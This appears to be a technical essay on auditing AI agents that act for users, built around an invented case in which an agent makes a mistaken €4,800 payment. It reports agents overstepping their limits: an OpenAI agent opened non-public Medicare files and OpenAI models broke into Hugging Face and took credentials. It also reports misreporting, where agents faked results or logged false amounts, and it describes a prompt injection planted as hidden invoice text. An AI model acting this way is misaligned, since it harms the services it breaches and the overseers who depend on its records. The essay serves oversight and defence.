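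These are warnings, not measurements of how people approve agents' requests. Some direct evidence comes from programming, where Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been sensible. To measure fatigue, a researcher would need to know how often users approved requests they should have refused, and whether this became more common as the number of prompts grew.

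Frequent questions also create a security risk. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets a program ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that a program could use elicitation to obtain passwords and then impersonate the user. The protocol's specification also warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

One alternative is the "flight plan" that NIST mentions, in which a user approves a set of agent actions together. Alice could review the morning's invoices as one list of suppliers and amounts, and the bank would accept only payments on the list. This reduces the number of prompts, but a wrong amount is easier to miss in a list of 60 than on a screen of its own.

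The bank could instead combine limits with approval. It might accept payments of up to €500 to known suppliers without asking, and send Alice a prompt for anything larger. The €4,800 payment might then have produced the only prompt of the day, and she would have been more likely to read it. The bank would also need a daily total, or an agent could make many small payments without a prompt. Its records should distinguish payments Alice approved from those that went through under a limit, because otherwise an auditor might think she made decisions that she didn't.

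### What NIST heard

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for advice on these problems in a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026). It proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The consultation ran until 2 April. The center asked how organisations use agents and which standards they follow. It also sought views on authorization, auditing, prompt injection and non-repudiation, which means evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action.

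Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said at the conference where Forrest spoke that about 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. According to Biometric Update, respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of the present ones. Galluzzo said more of them favoured extensions, but he gave no figures. The respondents chose to take part, and some sell identity products, so their balance of opinion may not match that of the firms and people who use agents.

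Some responses directly addressed the gap between permission and intent. FAI's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposed tying an agent's permissions to a person's declared intent, partly to prevent prompt injection. That would help if Alice declared a payee and an amount, but a declaration such as "pay our suppliers" would still permit a €4,800 payment, just as `payments:create` does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes other comments to NIST on AI agents, in which two industry coalitions asked for delegation that is "precise, limited, and enforceable". They wanted people to be able to authorize specific tasks without handing over their main credentials.

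In its August blog post, which draws on the responses, NIST reported that people commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. It concluded that for consumers, the secure way to use an agent must also be the easy way. This counts against relying on approval alone, since a clerk who is tired of prompts can give the assistant her password to avoid them. NIST has since decided that the project will cover consumers' agents as well as companies'. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.

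NIST followed this in October with ten design principles, which the comments helped to shape. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for human involvement when the stakes are high, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. A €500 limit at the bank provides this separation, because the bank enforces it whatever the assistant has read or concluded. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations with both companies' and consumers' agents.

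## What an auditor can reconstruct

The payment sub-agent's token was valid from 10:02:05 to 10:03:05. If the firm notices the €4,800 payment that afternoon, the token will have expired and the sub-agent will probably have discarded it, so an auditor has to work from what each system logged. If the bank's payment service read the actor claim but logged only `user=alice`, its entry is the same as if the sub-agent had impersonated her.

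Compliance rules don't necessarily prevent this. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposed format for recording what agents do and say, compares eleven frameworks that bear on logging. Under most of them, logs should attribute actions to somebody. But the wording it quotes from SOC 2, an auditing standard for service companies, calls for "the process or user who initiated the activity", so one name may be enough, as with the NIST control.

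### Two logs and one identifier

Two of the bank's systems handle the token. The authorization server records which program asked for it, which tokens that program exchanged, and the consent on file. The payment service records the amount, the payee and whether the payment went through.

The token's `jti` can connect the two logs. Suppose the authorization server writes a line for every token it issues, with the old token's identifier under `in` and the new one's under `out`:

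```
10:00:00Z issue                out=a41c10 sub=alice client=firm-assistant
10:02:00Z exchange in=a41c10   out=b91f06 sub=alice act=firm-assistant
10:02:05Z exchange in=b91f06   out=c93f27 sub=alice act=svc-payment-agent
```

The payment service writes:

```
10:02:11Z payment.create EUR 4800.00 success jti=c93f27
```

The auditor looks up `c93f27` in the authorization server's log and traces it back to `b91f06`, then to `a41c10`, and finally to Alice's login. The auditor can therefore identify Alice and both agents, even though the payment entry doesn't identify anyone.

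An entry with `user=alice actor=svc-payment-agent` and no `jti` is easier to read but harder to trace. If the sub-agent made thirty payments for Alice that morning, the auditor would have to match entries by time, and several exchanges might fit. A service that can look up the authorization server's log therefore gains most from recording the `jti`. If another organisation holds that log, the service should record the names as well, because it may never see the log.

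Logging the whole token would preserve every claim, but anyone who can read the log could use a bearer token until it expires. The service could prevent this by removing the signature before logging the token, but the auditor could then no longer verify who issued it.

### Cloud logs

Some large cloud products already support this kind of matching. When a program asks AWS for temporary credentials, the CloudTrail entry includes their access key ID. Entries for later requests made with those credentials have the same ID in their `userIdentity` block. Microsoft's login system, Entra, puts a token identifier in a claim called `uti` and records the same value in its sign-in log. The activity log for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, also records it, so an investigator can trace a request to the login behind it.

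Entra also keeps separate lists of logins in which a person took part, logins that software performed on a user's behalf, and logins by applications using their own credentials. An agent that sometimes acts for Alice and sometimes uses its own credentials could leave entries in two of these lists, and a search for her name would find only some of those entries.

These identifiers connect a request to a credential, but they don't connect the credential to an instruction. Neither CloudTrail nor the Entra sign-in log has a field for what Alice asked her assistant to do. The identifiers also don't carry over from one provider to another. If the firm uses Entra and the bank issues its own tokens, the bank's token has a new identifier that the firm's log doesn't contain.

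### Trace identifiers and parent events

Alice's payment used three tokens, each with its own `jti`, but a trace identifier stays the same for the whole task. Every system that handles part of the task copies the trace identifier into its records. Each record can also contain a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to it. Engineers already use both identifiers to find which part of a large website is slow, and W3C Trace Context is a standard for passing them between systems.

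Parent identifiers give the order of events even when clocks disagree. Suppose the assistant calls the sub-agent at 10:02:03, and the sub-agent, whose clock is ten seconds slow, records its request to the bank at 10:02:01. If the auditor sorts the records by time, the sub-agent seems to have acted before the assistant called it. But the record of the request lists the assistant's call as its parent, so the auditor can correct the order.

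*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes extending this method to agents. It argues that trace identifiers need to travel with information about identity, delegation and permission. Each request would carry an "audit context" with the trace and parent identifiers, the current actor, the party it acts for, the chain of parties so far, and a reference to the current authorization.

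The context could be a claim inside the token or a set of headers on the web request. Headers would help with the services Sweeney described, which accept only a cookie or an API key, because the sub-agent could attach the trace identifier without a token from an authorization server. But the service would have to log the header, and the header would be only the sub-agent's own statement.

Kühlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders, and their examples don't fully match their definitions. They define a human user as the `sub` of any token issued for the task. But in their sample token, `sub` is `agent-42`, and the user appears only in the audit claim. A service that logged `sub` and ignored the audit claim would have no record of the user.

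### Four kinds of record

The architecture sorts audit records into four types:

| Record | What it contains | Who produces it | In Alice's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals, refusals, and conversations between agents | The user's side, in practice the application she types into; for messages between agents, presumably the agents | Alice's instruction; the assistant's message to the sub-agent |
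| Action | A call to a tool or service | The agent, with a matching record from the service | The request for €4,800 |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with what scope and limits | The agent that delegates | The assistant's handover to the sub-agent |
| Authorization transition | The permissions before and after a change, its cause, and who made it | No single party; here, the authorization server | The sub-agent's new permission to make payments |

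Kühlewind and Birkholz are not entirely clear about who writes action records. In their overview, the agent writes them and services write separate "service records". Elsewhere they define an action record as one made where the action took effect, and they want each service to record the request as it observed it, "not as reported by the Agent". For a payment, an auditor needs both the agent's record and the service's. If the sub-agent recorded €480 and the bank recorded €4,800, either one record is wrong or something changed the request on the way.

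They also want the auditing service to be separate from the agent it records. An agent's own log is useful to the firm's engineers, but it is weak evidence for a bank in dispute with the firm. The architecture also allows agents to keep their own stores and send each other copies, but this requires trusting whoever runs them.

The sample delegation record contains the two agents, a scope and an expiry time. World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer gave a longer list at a webinar on 11 November. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she said that the record of a grant should include:

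- the principal, the grantor and the actor;
- the permitted acts and their limits;
- whether the actor may act alone or only jointly with others;
- whether the grant is still valid;
- whether the actor may delegate it further.

Recording the principal and the grantor separately would be useful at Alice's firm, where an administrator may have approved the assistant for her. The entry for onward delegation would also show whether the assistant was allowed to use a sub-agent.

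### The authority in force

Each authorization transition record describes one change in what somebody may do. To find the authority at a given moment, the auditor sorts the changes by time and takes the state after the last one made at or before that moment.

For the sub-agent, the sequence is short:

```
10:02:05  none             -> payments:create   cause: token exchange
10:03:05  payments:create  -> none              cause: expiry
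```

At 10:02:11 the sub-agent had permission to make payments of any amount. If the assistant had passed on a limit of €480, the recorded state at that moment would have included the limit, and the auditor could see that the payment exceeded it. If Alice had withdrawn the permission at 10:02:08, the sequence would show that the bank paid three seconds after the permission ended.

The sample records in the architecture contain such a mismatch. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with the permission `calendar.write`. In another record with the same trace identifier, the user's approval adds `calendar.write` at 10:02. If the two records belong to a single task, the agent acted two minutes before it had permission, which is what an auditor would be looking for. Kühlewind and Birkholz probably wrote the samples as separate illustrations.

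The sample transition record also omits the party whose permissions changed, though it identifies the user who approved the change. With only one agent, that party is obvious. In Alice's payment, however, both agents receive permission within five seconds, and the assistant may still have its permission when the sub-agent's expires. The record therefore needs to name the permission holder, and the auditor needs a separate sequence of transitions for each holder.

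Some changes to a user's permissions don't appear in any token. If the bank had lowered Alice's payment limit from €10,000 to €2,000 the week before, the tokens of 7 October would look the same, but she would not have been allowed to pay €4,800. An auditor who reads only the authorization server's log could miss this, so the sequence also has to include changes to account settings and to the bank's rules.

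### The AUDIT proposal

The architecture is part of an effort to start a working group at the IETF called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz announced it on 19 May 2026 and asked for comments on a draft charter. The group would write the architecture, common record formats, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. It would not set auditing policies, so a bank or its regulator would still decide what the bank has to log.

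Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, then requested a session to form the group, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents. The request listed about 100 expected participants. According to the request, existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happened, but organisations have no shared way to connect a user's intent, the delegations, the permissions and the resulting actions.

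The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a "birds of a feather" session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether there is enough interest in a topic. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Speakers were to cover three uses: an individual's agent, a company's cloud systems, and the auditing of audio and text.

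The agenda doesn't show how the participants answered. A session of this kind can't create a working group without approval from the IETF's leadership, and it is unclear whether AUDIT will become one. The architecture is an individual draft that expires on 11 March 2027.

### Rebuilding the payment

Suppose that the firm and the bank had nevertheless kept all these records, and that both give them to an auditor. Every record has the same trace identifier. The times and identifiers are invented:

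| ID | Time | Recorded by | Event | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z0 | 10:00:00 | Authorization server | Alice logs in; the assistant receives token `a41c10` | none |
| i1 | 10:01:48 | Chat application | Alice tells the assistant to pay an invoice | none |
| a1 | 10:01:53 | Assistant | The assistant opens the invoice | i1 |
| z1 | 10:02:00 | Authorization server | The assistant exchanges `a41c10` for `b91f06` | i1 |
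| d1 | 10:02:03 | Assistant | The assistant delegates payment to the sub-agent | i1 |
| i2 | 10:02:03 | Assistant | The assistant sends the sub-agent its instructions | d1 |
| z2 | 10:02:05 | Authorization server | The sub-agent exchanges `b91f06` for `c93f27` | d1 |
| a2 | 10:02:11 | Sub-agent | The sub-agent requests a payment | i2 |
| s1 | 10:02:11 | Payment service | The bank pays €4,800, using token `c93f27` | a2 |

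The auditor works backwards from the payment:

1. Record s1 contains the amount, the payee and the token `c93f27`.
2. The token identifier leads to z2, which names the sub-agent as the current actor and Alice as the subject. Going from `c93f27` to `b91f06` leads to z1, and from there `a41c10` leads to Alice's login in z0.
3. The transition records show that the sub-agent had permission to make payments at 10:02:11.
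4. The parent identifiers lead from s1 to the sub-agent's request, then to the assistant's message and its delegation, and finally to Alice's instruction in i1.

An auditor can trace the token identifiers back to a login and the parent identifiers back to an instruction, then check one against the other. If the login was Alice's but the instruction came from another clerk's conversation, the sub-agent used a token from the wrong task, which the auditor could not detect from either trace alone.

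The bank holds only z0, z1, z2 and s1. From these it can establish that a program that logged in for Alice passed authority to a second program, which paid €4,800. It can't trace the payment further back, because the parent of s1 is a record at the firm. The firm holds the other five records, which include Alice's instruction and the messages between the agents, but not the request as the bank received it.

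### Three histories

Any of the following could have produced the extra zero:

- **Alice's mistake.** She typed 4800 instead of 480, and both agents passed the amount on.
- **Text in the invoice.** Alice typed 480. The invoice contained hidden text telling its reader to pay ten times the amount, and the assistant told the sub-agent to pay 4800.
- **A lost decimal point.** Alice typed 480, and the assistant passed it on as `480.0`, which is how many programming languages write that number. The sub-agent dropped the point and paid 4800.

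| Record | Alice's mistake | Text in the invoice | Lost decimal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the final token | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Actors in the final token | Sub-agent, assistant | Sub-agent, assistant | Sub-agent, assistant |
| Scope | `payments:create` | `payments:create` | `payments:create` |
| Exchanges in the authorization server's log | `a41c10` → `b91f06` → `c93f27` | `a41c10` → `b91f06` → `c93f27` | `a41c10` → `b91f06` → `c93f27` |
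| Bank's payment record (s1) | €4,800 | €4,800 | €4,800 |
| Sub-agent's request (a2) | 4800 | 4800 | 4800 |
| Alice's message (i1) | **4800** | 480 | 480 |
| Invoice as the assistant received it (a1) | €480 | **€480 and hidden text** | €480 |
| Assistant's message to the sub-agent (i2) | 4800 | 4800 | **480.0** |

The token records are identical because all three histories involve the same parties, permissions and exchanges. A better actor claim wouldn't help an auditor tell the histories apart, and signatures from both agents would help only if they covered the amount. The bank's record and the sub-agent's request both come after the error, so they can only confirm that it had already happened.

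The auditor can use Alice's message and the assistant's message to the sub-agent to narrow down where the error began. If both contain 4800, it began with Alice. If hers contains 480 and the assistant's contains 4800, it began in the assistant. If both contain 480, it began in the sub-agent. Both messages are interaction records, which an authorization server never receives.

The format proposed by Birkholz and colleagues has places for this evidence. It separates messages, tool calls, their results and, where available, the model's reasoning. Alice's instruction would be a message, the invoice would be the result of opening a file, and the assistant's request to the sub-agent could be a tool call. They also quote the payment card industry's guidance on AI, under which logs should be "sufficient to audit the prompt inputs and reasoning process".

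The format gives prompts the type `user`, so if the sub-agent keeps its own record of the conversation, the assistant's message may appear there as coming from the "user". An auditor who read only that record could think Alice wrote it.

To tell planted text from an ordinary misreading, the auditor also needs the invoice. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that action records refer to a tool's output by its hash instead of including the output. If a1 follows this recommendation, it contains only a hash of the invoice. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that a file the firm still has is the one the assistant opened, but can't recover the hidden text from the hash if somebody has deleted the file.

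Finding hidden text still wouldn't prove that it caused the error. A line like "the invoice asks for ten times the amount" in the assistant's recorded reasoning would be a strong lead, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions.

An engineer could also run the assistant again, with and without the hidden text. If it asked for €4,800 in 90 of 100 runs with the text and in none without it, the text would be the likely cause. The test needs the same model, instructions and settings as on 7 October, and the vendor may have replaced the model since then. Even a perfect copy of that setup would only show how the assistant tends to respond to such an invoice, which is probably the closest an auditor can get to the cause of a single payment.

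### Questions about the payment

With the full set of records, the auditor can answer five questions:

- **Who made the request?** The payment sub-agent, under the account `svc-payment-agent`.
- **For whom?** Alice, according to the authorization server.
- **Through whom?** The assistant.
- **With what permission?** `payments:create`, with no limit on the amount.
- **When?** At 10:02:11 on 7 October.

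Today's systems support some of these answers much better than others. In the webinar that Biometric Update reported on, Eichholtzer rated the infrastructure for government services as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone is allowed to represent a company. A way to confirm that a particular action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built". Her ratings concern public services, but Alice's bank faces the same questions, including whether Alice is allowed to represent the firm.

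An auditor can use the trail to narrow the error down to Alice, the assistant or the sub-agent, but not to establish why the payment was for €4,800. The invoice may suggest an explanation. However, although the trail records the request behind a payment, it doesn't record what caused a model's output.

The trail also doesn't show whether Alice meant to pay the amount she typed. If she wrote 4800 in her message and the invoice is for €480, she probably made a typing mistake, but the firm might also have owed the supplier €4,320 from September, and she might have decided to pay both bills at once. Her message would be the same in either case, so the auditor would have to look at the firm's accounts or ask her.

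## Missing, false and withheld entries

The auditor of Alice's payment had nine records, all present, accurate and readable. Records in real audit trails can lack any of these properties. If the bank never logged the payment, the entry is missing. If the sub-agent requested €4,800 but wrote 480 in its own log, the entry is false. If the firm has Alice's message but gives the auditor only a hash of it, the entry is withheld.

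Missing, false and withheld entries need different remedies. A signature can expose a change to an entry, but it can't supply an entry that nobody made. Whoever holds a withheld entry can still release it. But when a search returns nothing, the auditor may not know whether no action took place, nobody recorded the action, or somebody is withholding the entry.

### Actions without an entry

An on-behalf-of token provides evidence only about requests that include it, so it provides none when an agent uses a browser cookie or an API key instead. A service may also accept a token without logging it, or delete its logs after a month. Systems that engineers use to find slow requests often keep only a sample, perhaps one request in a hundred, so they may have no record of the payment someone is investigating. According to Help Net Security, Traefik Labs advertises unsampled audit records that include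 refused requests.

Parent identifiers can expose some gaps. If the sub-agent's request, a2, is missing, the bank's record s1 has a parent that the auditor can't find. But s1 is the last event in the chain and no other record refers to it, so if the bank had left it out, the remaining eight records would contain no broken link. The auditor would have to notice that a2 has no matching record from the bank, or find the €4,800 on the firm's bank statement.

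### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates this to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC. An investigator comparing logs from two countries could easily mistake this one event for two.

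OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

According to the email, the agent had not needed a private account or password, so the portal had no login to record and no on-behalf-of token that could have named OpenAI or its agent. Such a token would have helped only if the portal had required one, and a site that publishes statistics has little reason to require a token from every visitor. An agent that gets around one access control may also get around the token check.

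Services Australia did have logs, and its staff reviewed them to make sure that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. At least some entries therefore existed, but nobody had recognised what they were. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

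OpenAI had the more useful records because it could connect the access to an agent and a task. If the agent's requests had included a trace identifier, Services Australia could have searched its logs for it instead of relying on OpenAI's description of what happened.

Finding such incidents afterwards is expensive. OpenAI said publicly in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 processors. It also said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The strength of that finding depends on which records OpenAI searched, because a missing entry is good evidence that no access occurred only if the log would have recorded it.

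### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company could describe thousands of the system's actions, but according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it had not determined which language model was behind them.

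On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal test. The two companies had made the connection only the day before. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts from an OpenAI presentation that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The credentials happened to give the two companies' records a common identifier.

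On-behalf-of tokens would probably not have helped Hugging Face trace the intrusion to OpenAI any sooner. If every Hugging Face system had required them, the records might have shown that nobody had delegated this access. But the records would not have identified OpenAI, because an intruder doesn't need to present a token that reveals who it is.

OpenAI's account also mentions stolen credentials, which may or may not have included on-behalf-of tokens. If they did, the log would have named the user and agent the stolen token was issued to, and the investigation would have started with the wrong parties.

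### Tokens tied to a key

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so a log entry can name the wrong sender even when every claim in the token is genuine. If a thief used a copy of the sub-agent's token to make a payment, the bank would still log `user=alice actor=svc-payment-agent`. Infosecurity Magazine also lists borrowed user tokens as one reason an agent's actions are hard to attribute.

The remedy is to tie the token to a key through the `cnf` claim. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth standard from 2023, is one way for the sender to prove that it holds the key:

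1. The sub-agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof that contains the public key. The authorization server puts a hash of that key into the token's `cnf` claim.
3. The sub-agent signs a new proof for each request to the bank.
4. The payment service checks the signature, and checks that the proof is recent, fits this request and uses the key named in the token.

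Decoded, the proof for Alice's payment might contain:

```
{
  "jti": "p-5581",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.bank.example/payments",
  "iat": 1791367331,
  "ath": (a hash of token c93f27)
}
```

The claims `htm` and `htu` give the method and address of the request, and `ath` ties the proof to one token. If the bank keeps the proof, an auditor can verify it long after the token expires. The auditor can also be fairly confident the bank didn't forge it, because the bank never had the private key.

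The proof shows that somebody with the sub-agent's key signed for a request to this address with this token. It doesn't include the amount, because DPoP doesn't cover the body of a request. A faulty gateway between the firm and the bank could change 480 to 4800 and the proof would still be valid. The firm could prevent this by also signing the body, which a separate standard covers. Neither signature helps if an attacker controls the sub-agent and can use its key.

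Key binding also depends on services rejecting tokens they should not accept. In 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Microsoft's actor tokens that could have let an attacker in one organisation act as a user in another.

### Records that an agent or operator can change

The sub-agent may request 4800 but write 480 in its log, either because of a bug or because something has gone wrong with the model's behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that more than 7% of the agent transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face incident contained results the agents had deliberately faked, though the investigators did not see agents alter the authoritative copies.

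The firm can also edit its records. If it expects to argue with the agent vendor about who bears the loss, it may be tempted to delete the assistant's message to the sub-agent. Signing the log doesn't prevent this if the firm holds the signing key, because it can sign the altered log.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose two optional safeguards, remote attestation and transparency logs. They also call for a separate auditing service, which would sign the records. They accept that one program may both run an agent and record it, but warn that the recorder may then collude with the agent.

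### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a computer provides evidence of what software it is running, and another party checks that evidence. A common arrangement works like this:

1. As the sub-agent's computer starts, it computes a hash of each program before running it and stores the hashes in a security chip.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a key that never leaves it.
3. A separate party, the verifier, compares them with the hashes of approved software and signs the result.
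4. The audit record of the payment request includes this result or a reference to it.

The auditor learns from such a record which version of the sub-agent was running at 10:02:11 and how the firm had configured it. This could help test the theory that the sub-agent lost a decimal point. An engineer could send `480.0` to the same version and see whether it requested 4800.

The evidence doesn't show that the approved version works correctly or recorded the right amount. Evidence from the firm's computer also doesn't cover the language model if the model runs on another company's servers.

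Attestations also vary in strength. Kühlewind and Birkholz use the term for anything from evidence that a verifier has checked to an agent's signature on its own statement, so the auditor has to find out which kind a record contains. They add that if no evidence was available, the record can include that fact. An auditor could then tell whether the computer couldn't produce evidence or somebody removed it from the record.

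### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a list to which an operator can add entries, but from which it can't remove or change any without detection. It usually stores hashes of records in a tree. With four of the records from Alice's payment, a simplified tree would be:

```
a = H(i1)     b = H(i2)     c = H(a2)     d = H(s1)

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
```

The log signs the root and issues a receipt for each record. The receipt for the bank's record, s1, contains c, H(a, b) and the signed root. An auditor with s1 and its receipt can compute d, then H(c, d), then the root, and check that it matches the signed root. Changing €4,800 to €480 in s1 would change d and therefore the root. The method works for very large logs because a receipt needs only about log₂ n hashes for n entries, or about 20 for a million.

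The receipt proves that this exact record was in the log when the operator signed the root. It doesn't prove that the record was true. If the sub-agent registered "requested 480", the log would preserve the false amount just as it would a correct one. The receipt also doesn't show that the firm registered every record. The firm could edit a record before registering it, which is why Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the systems that produced them, or as soon as the network allows.

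The log's operator could also try to cheat by discarding recent entries and signing a new root, or by showing the firm and the bank different histories. To guard against rewritten histories, Traefik Labs' product uses an independent witness that stores each signed root it accepts and checks that every later root extends the same history. The witness receives only hashes and proofs, not the records' contents. In its announcement, Traefik Labs promises protection for history that a witness has already checked, which leaves entries added since the last check unprotected. If the witness checks every hour, the operator has up to an hour to rewrite a new entry.

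### Limits of the auditing architecture

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that, even with both safeguards, their architecture doesn't solve the case of a service that refuses to record what happened. Alice's payment left other evidence, because the firm's balance fell by €4,800 and the supplier's rose by the same amount. If a service let an agent read a file and kept no record, there would be much less evidence. The operator's records might show what the agent received, but nobody could check them against the service's.

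They also exclude collusion by operators across all roles. If one company ran the agents, the authorization server, the service, the auditing service and the transparency log, it could produce a consistent false history with valid signatures throughout. Using several verifiers and transparency logs, run by different parties, makes this harder.

The last exclusion is the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether it tries to do what its user wants. If hidden text in the invoice caused the assistant to request ten times the amount, every record could be complete and accurate even though the bank had paid €4,800.

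### What the trail reveals about a user

More records help the auditor, but they can also expose the user to every service that receives them. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a trace identifier reveals that a larger task exists and roughly how large it is, while parent identifiers reveal its structure. The list of agents shows which ones took part earlier. Companies already use similar data from ordinary tracing systems to build profiles of customers' accounts, and attackers use it to study their targets.

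If the assistant uses the same trace identifier to download the invoice from the supplier's website and to pay it at the bank, the supplier and the bank could compare logs and tell that the requests belonged to the same task. Agents' names can reveal more. If a payment passed through an agent called `insolvency-adviser`, the bank might reconsider the firm's overdraft, even though the payment itself contained no sign of money trouble.

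The risk is greater with personal agents. Flanagan describes a traveller who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A log of visits to airline websites would show only that she was looking for a flight. An audit trail that includes her instruction would also show her medical condition, her budget and her interview plans. Flanagan points out that nobody involved in the booking necessarily needs all of this, and she worries that somebody may be able to piece it together.

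### Withholding parts of the trail

**Pairwise identifiers** give each service a different name for the same task or user. The firm could compute them with a secret key k:

```
for the bank:      HMAC(k, "trace-2210" + "bank")
for the supplier:  HMAC(k, "trace-2210" + "supplier")
```

With pairwise identifiers, the bank and the supplier would see unrelated strings, so an auditor couldn't search both logs for one identifier and would have to ask the firm for the matching pair. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest pairwise identifiers for cases where nobody needs to correlate the records, but an auditor usually can't predict which cases those will be.

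**Encryption to the auditor** keeps the common identifier but makes it unreadable to services. The bank stores an encrypted copy of `trace-2210`, which only a chosen auditor can decrypt. The encryption has to produce a different string each time, or the encrypted copy would itself serve as a common identifier. The auditor can still use the identifier to link records from different services, but neither the bank nor a court's expert without the key can.

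**Hashed payloads** let a log record Alice's message without revealing it. If the firm later deletes the message, the auditor may be unable to tell her mistake from an agent's. A hash alone also protects short messages poorly. There are only a million possible amounts from €0.01 to €10,000.00, so anyone who knew the rest of the message could hash every version and find the match within seconds. Adding a long random value to the message before hashing prevents this, but the entry still reveals that an interaction took place and when.

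**Limited disclosure of the chain** controls which agents a service can see. In the scheme of Prasad and colleagues, full disclosure would show the bank both the assistant and the sub-agent, while actor-only disclosure would show it just the sub-agent. Under subset disclosure, the authorization server selects some agents and keeps them in order, or omits the actor claim. The draft's examples are full disclosure for an emergency change to critical infrastructure, subset disclosure for a review of a company merger, and actor-only disclosure when a bank processes wire payments.

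A subset can mislead an auditor who takes it for the whole chain. If the server showed only the first and last of five agents, the first might seem to have called the last directly. The bank also can't refuse payments that came through `firm-assistant` if it never sees that name. An auditor can still use the chain's constant identifier, `acti`, to ask the authorization server for the hidden agents, but two services could also use the identifier to match their records.

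Each measure leaves the auditor dependent on somebody:

| Measure | What the auditor sees | What the auditor loses | Who may be able to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise identifiers | A different identifier at each service | One search across all logs | The firm |
| Encryption to the auditor | The identifier, but only with the right key | Nothing with the key, all continuity without it | The chosen auditor |
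| Hashed payload | A hash of Alice's message | The amount she typed | Anyone who kept the message |
| Subset disclosure | The agents that the server selected | The other agents, and how many there were | The authorization server |
| Actor-only disclosure | The sub-agent | The assistant | The authorization server |

A withheld entry can become a missing one. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that when a request leaves an organisation, an opaque identifier could replace the list of agents, and only the originating side would keep the record of what it stands for. In a dispute between the firm and the bank, the firm would then control evidence against itself. If it lost that record, nobody could recover the assistant's name from the bank's log. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with their aim that an auditing service on either side should be able to understand a handover without access to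 the other side's systems.

Keys raise the same problem as names. McGuinness lets an actor receipt preserve the `cnf` value from an earlier handover, if the deployment's disclosure policy permits. For Alice's payment, this would show which key the assistant's token was tied to, even though the final token is tied to the sub-agent's key. But if the assistant used the same key everywhere, services could recognise the assistant by that key even if every other identifier were different.

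### Correlation and continuity

Kühlewind and Birkholz also use a flight as an example. A traveller asks for a cheap ticket but gets a non-cancellable business-class one after three agents handle the request: her own, a booking agency's and an airline's. Without linked records, she can't show which agent was at fault and may have trouble getting a refund. The identifiers that would let her show this are the same ones Flanagan fears services could use to profile her.

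The disagreement narrows if the link exists but services can't use it. The bank doesn't need to know that Alice's payment and the download from the supplier's website belong to one task, but an auditor does, though only after something has gone wrong. Pairwise identifiers would satisfy both if a trusted party kept the mapping between them long enough and had to disclose it in a dispute.

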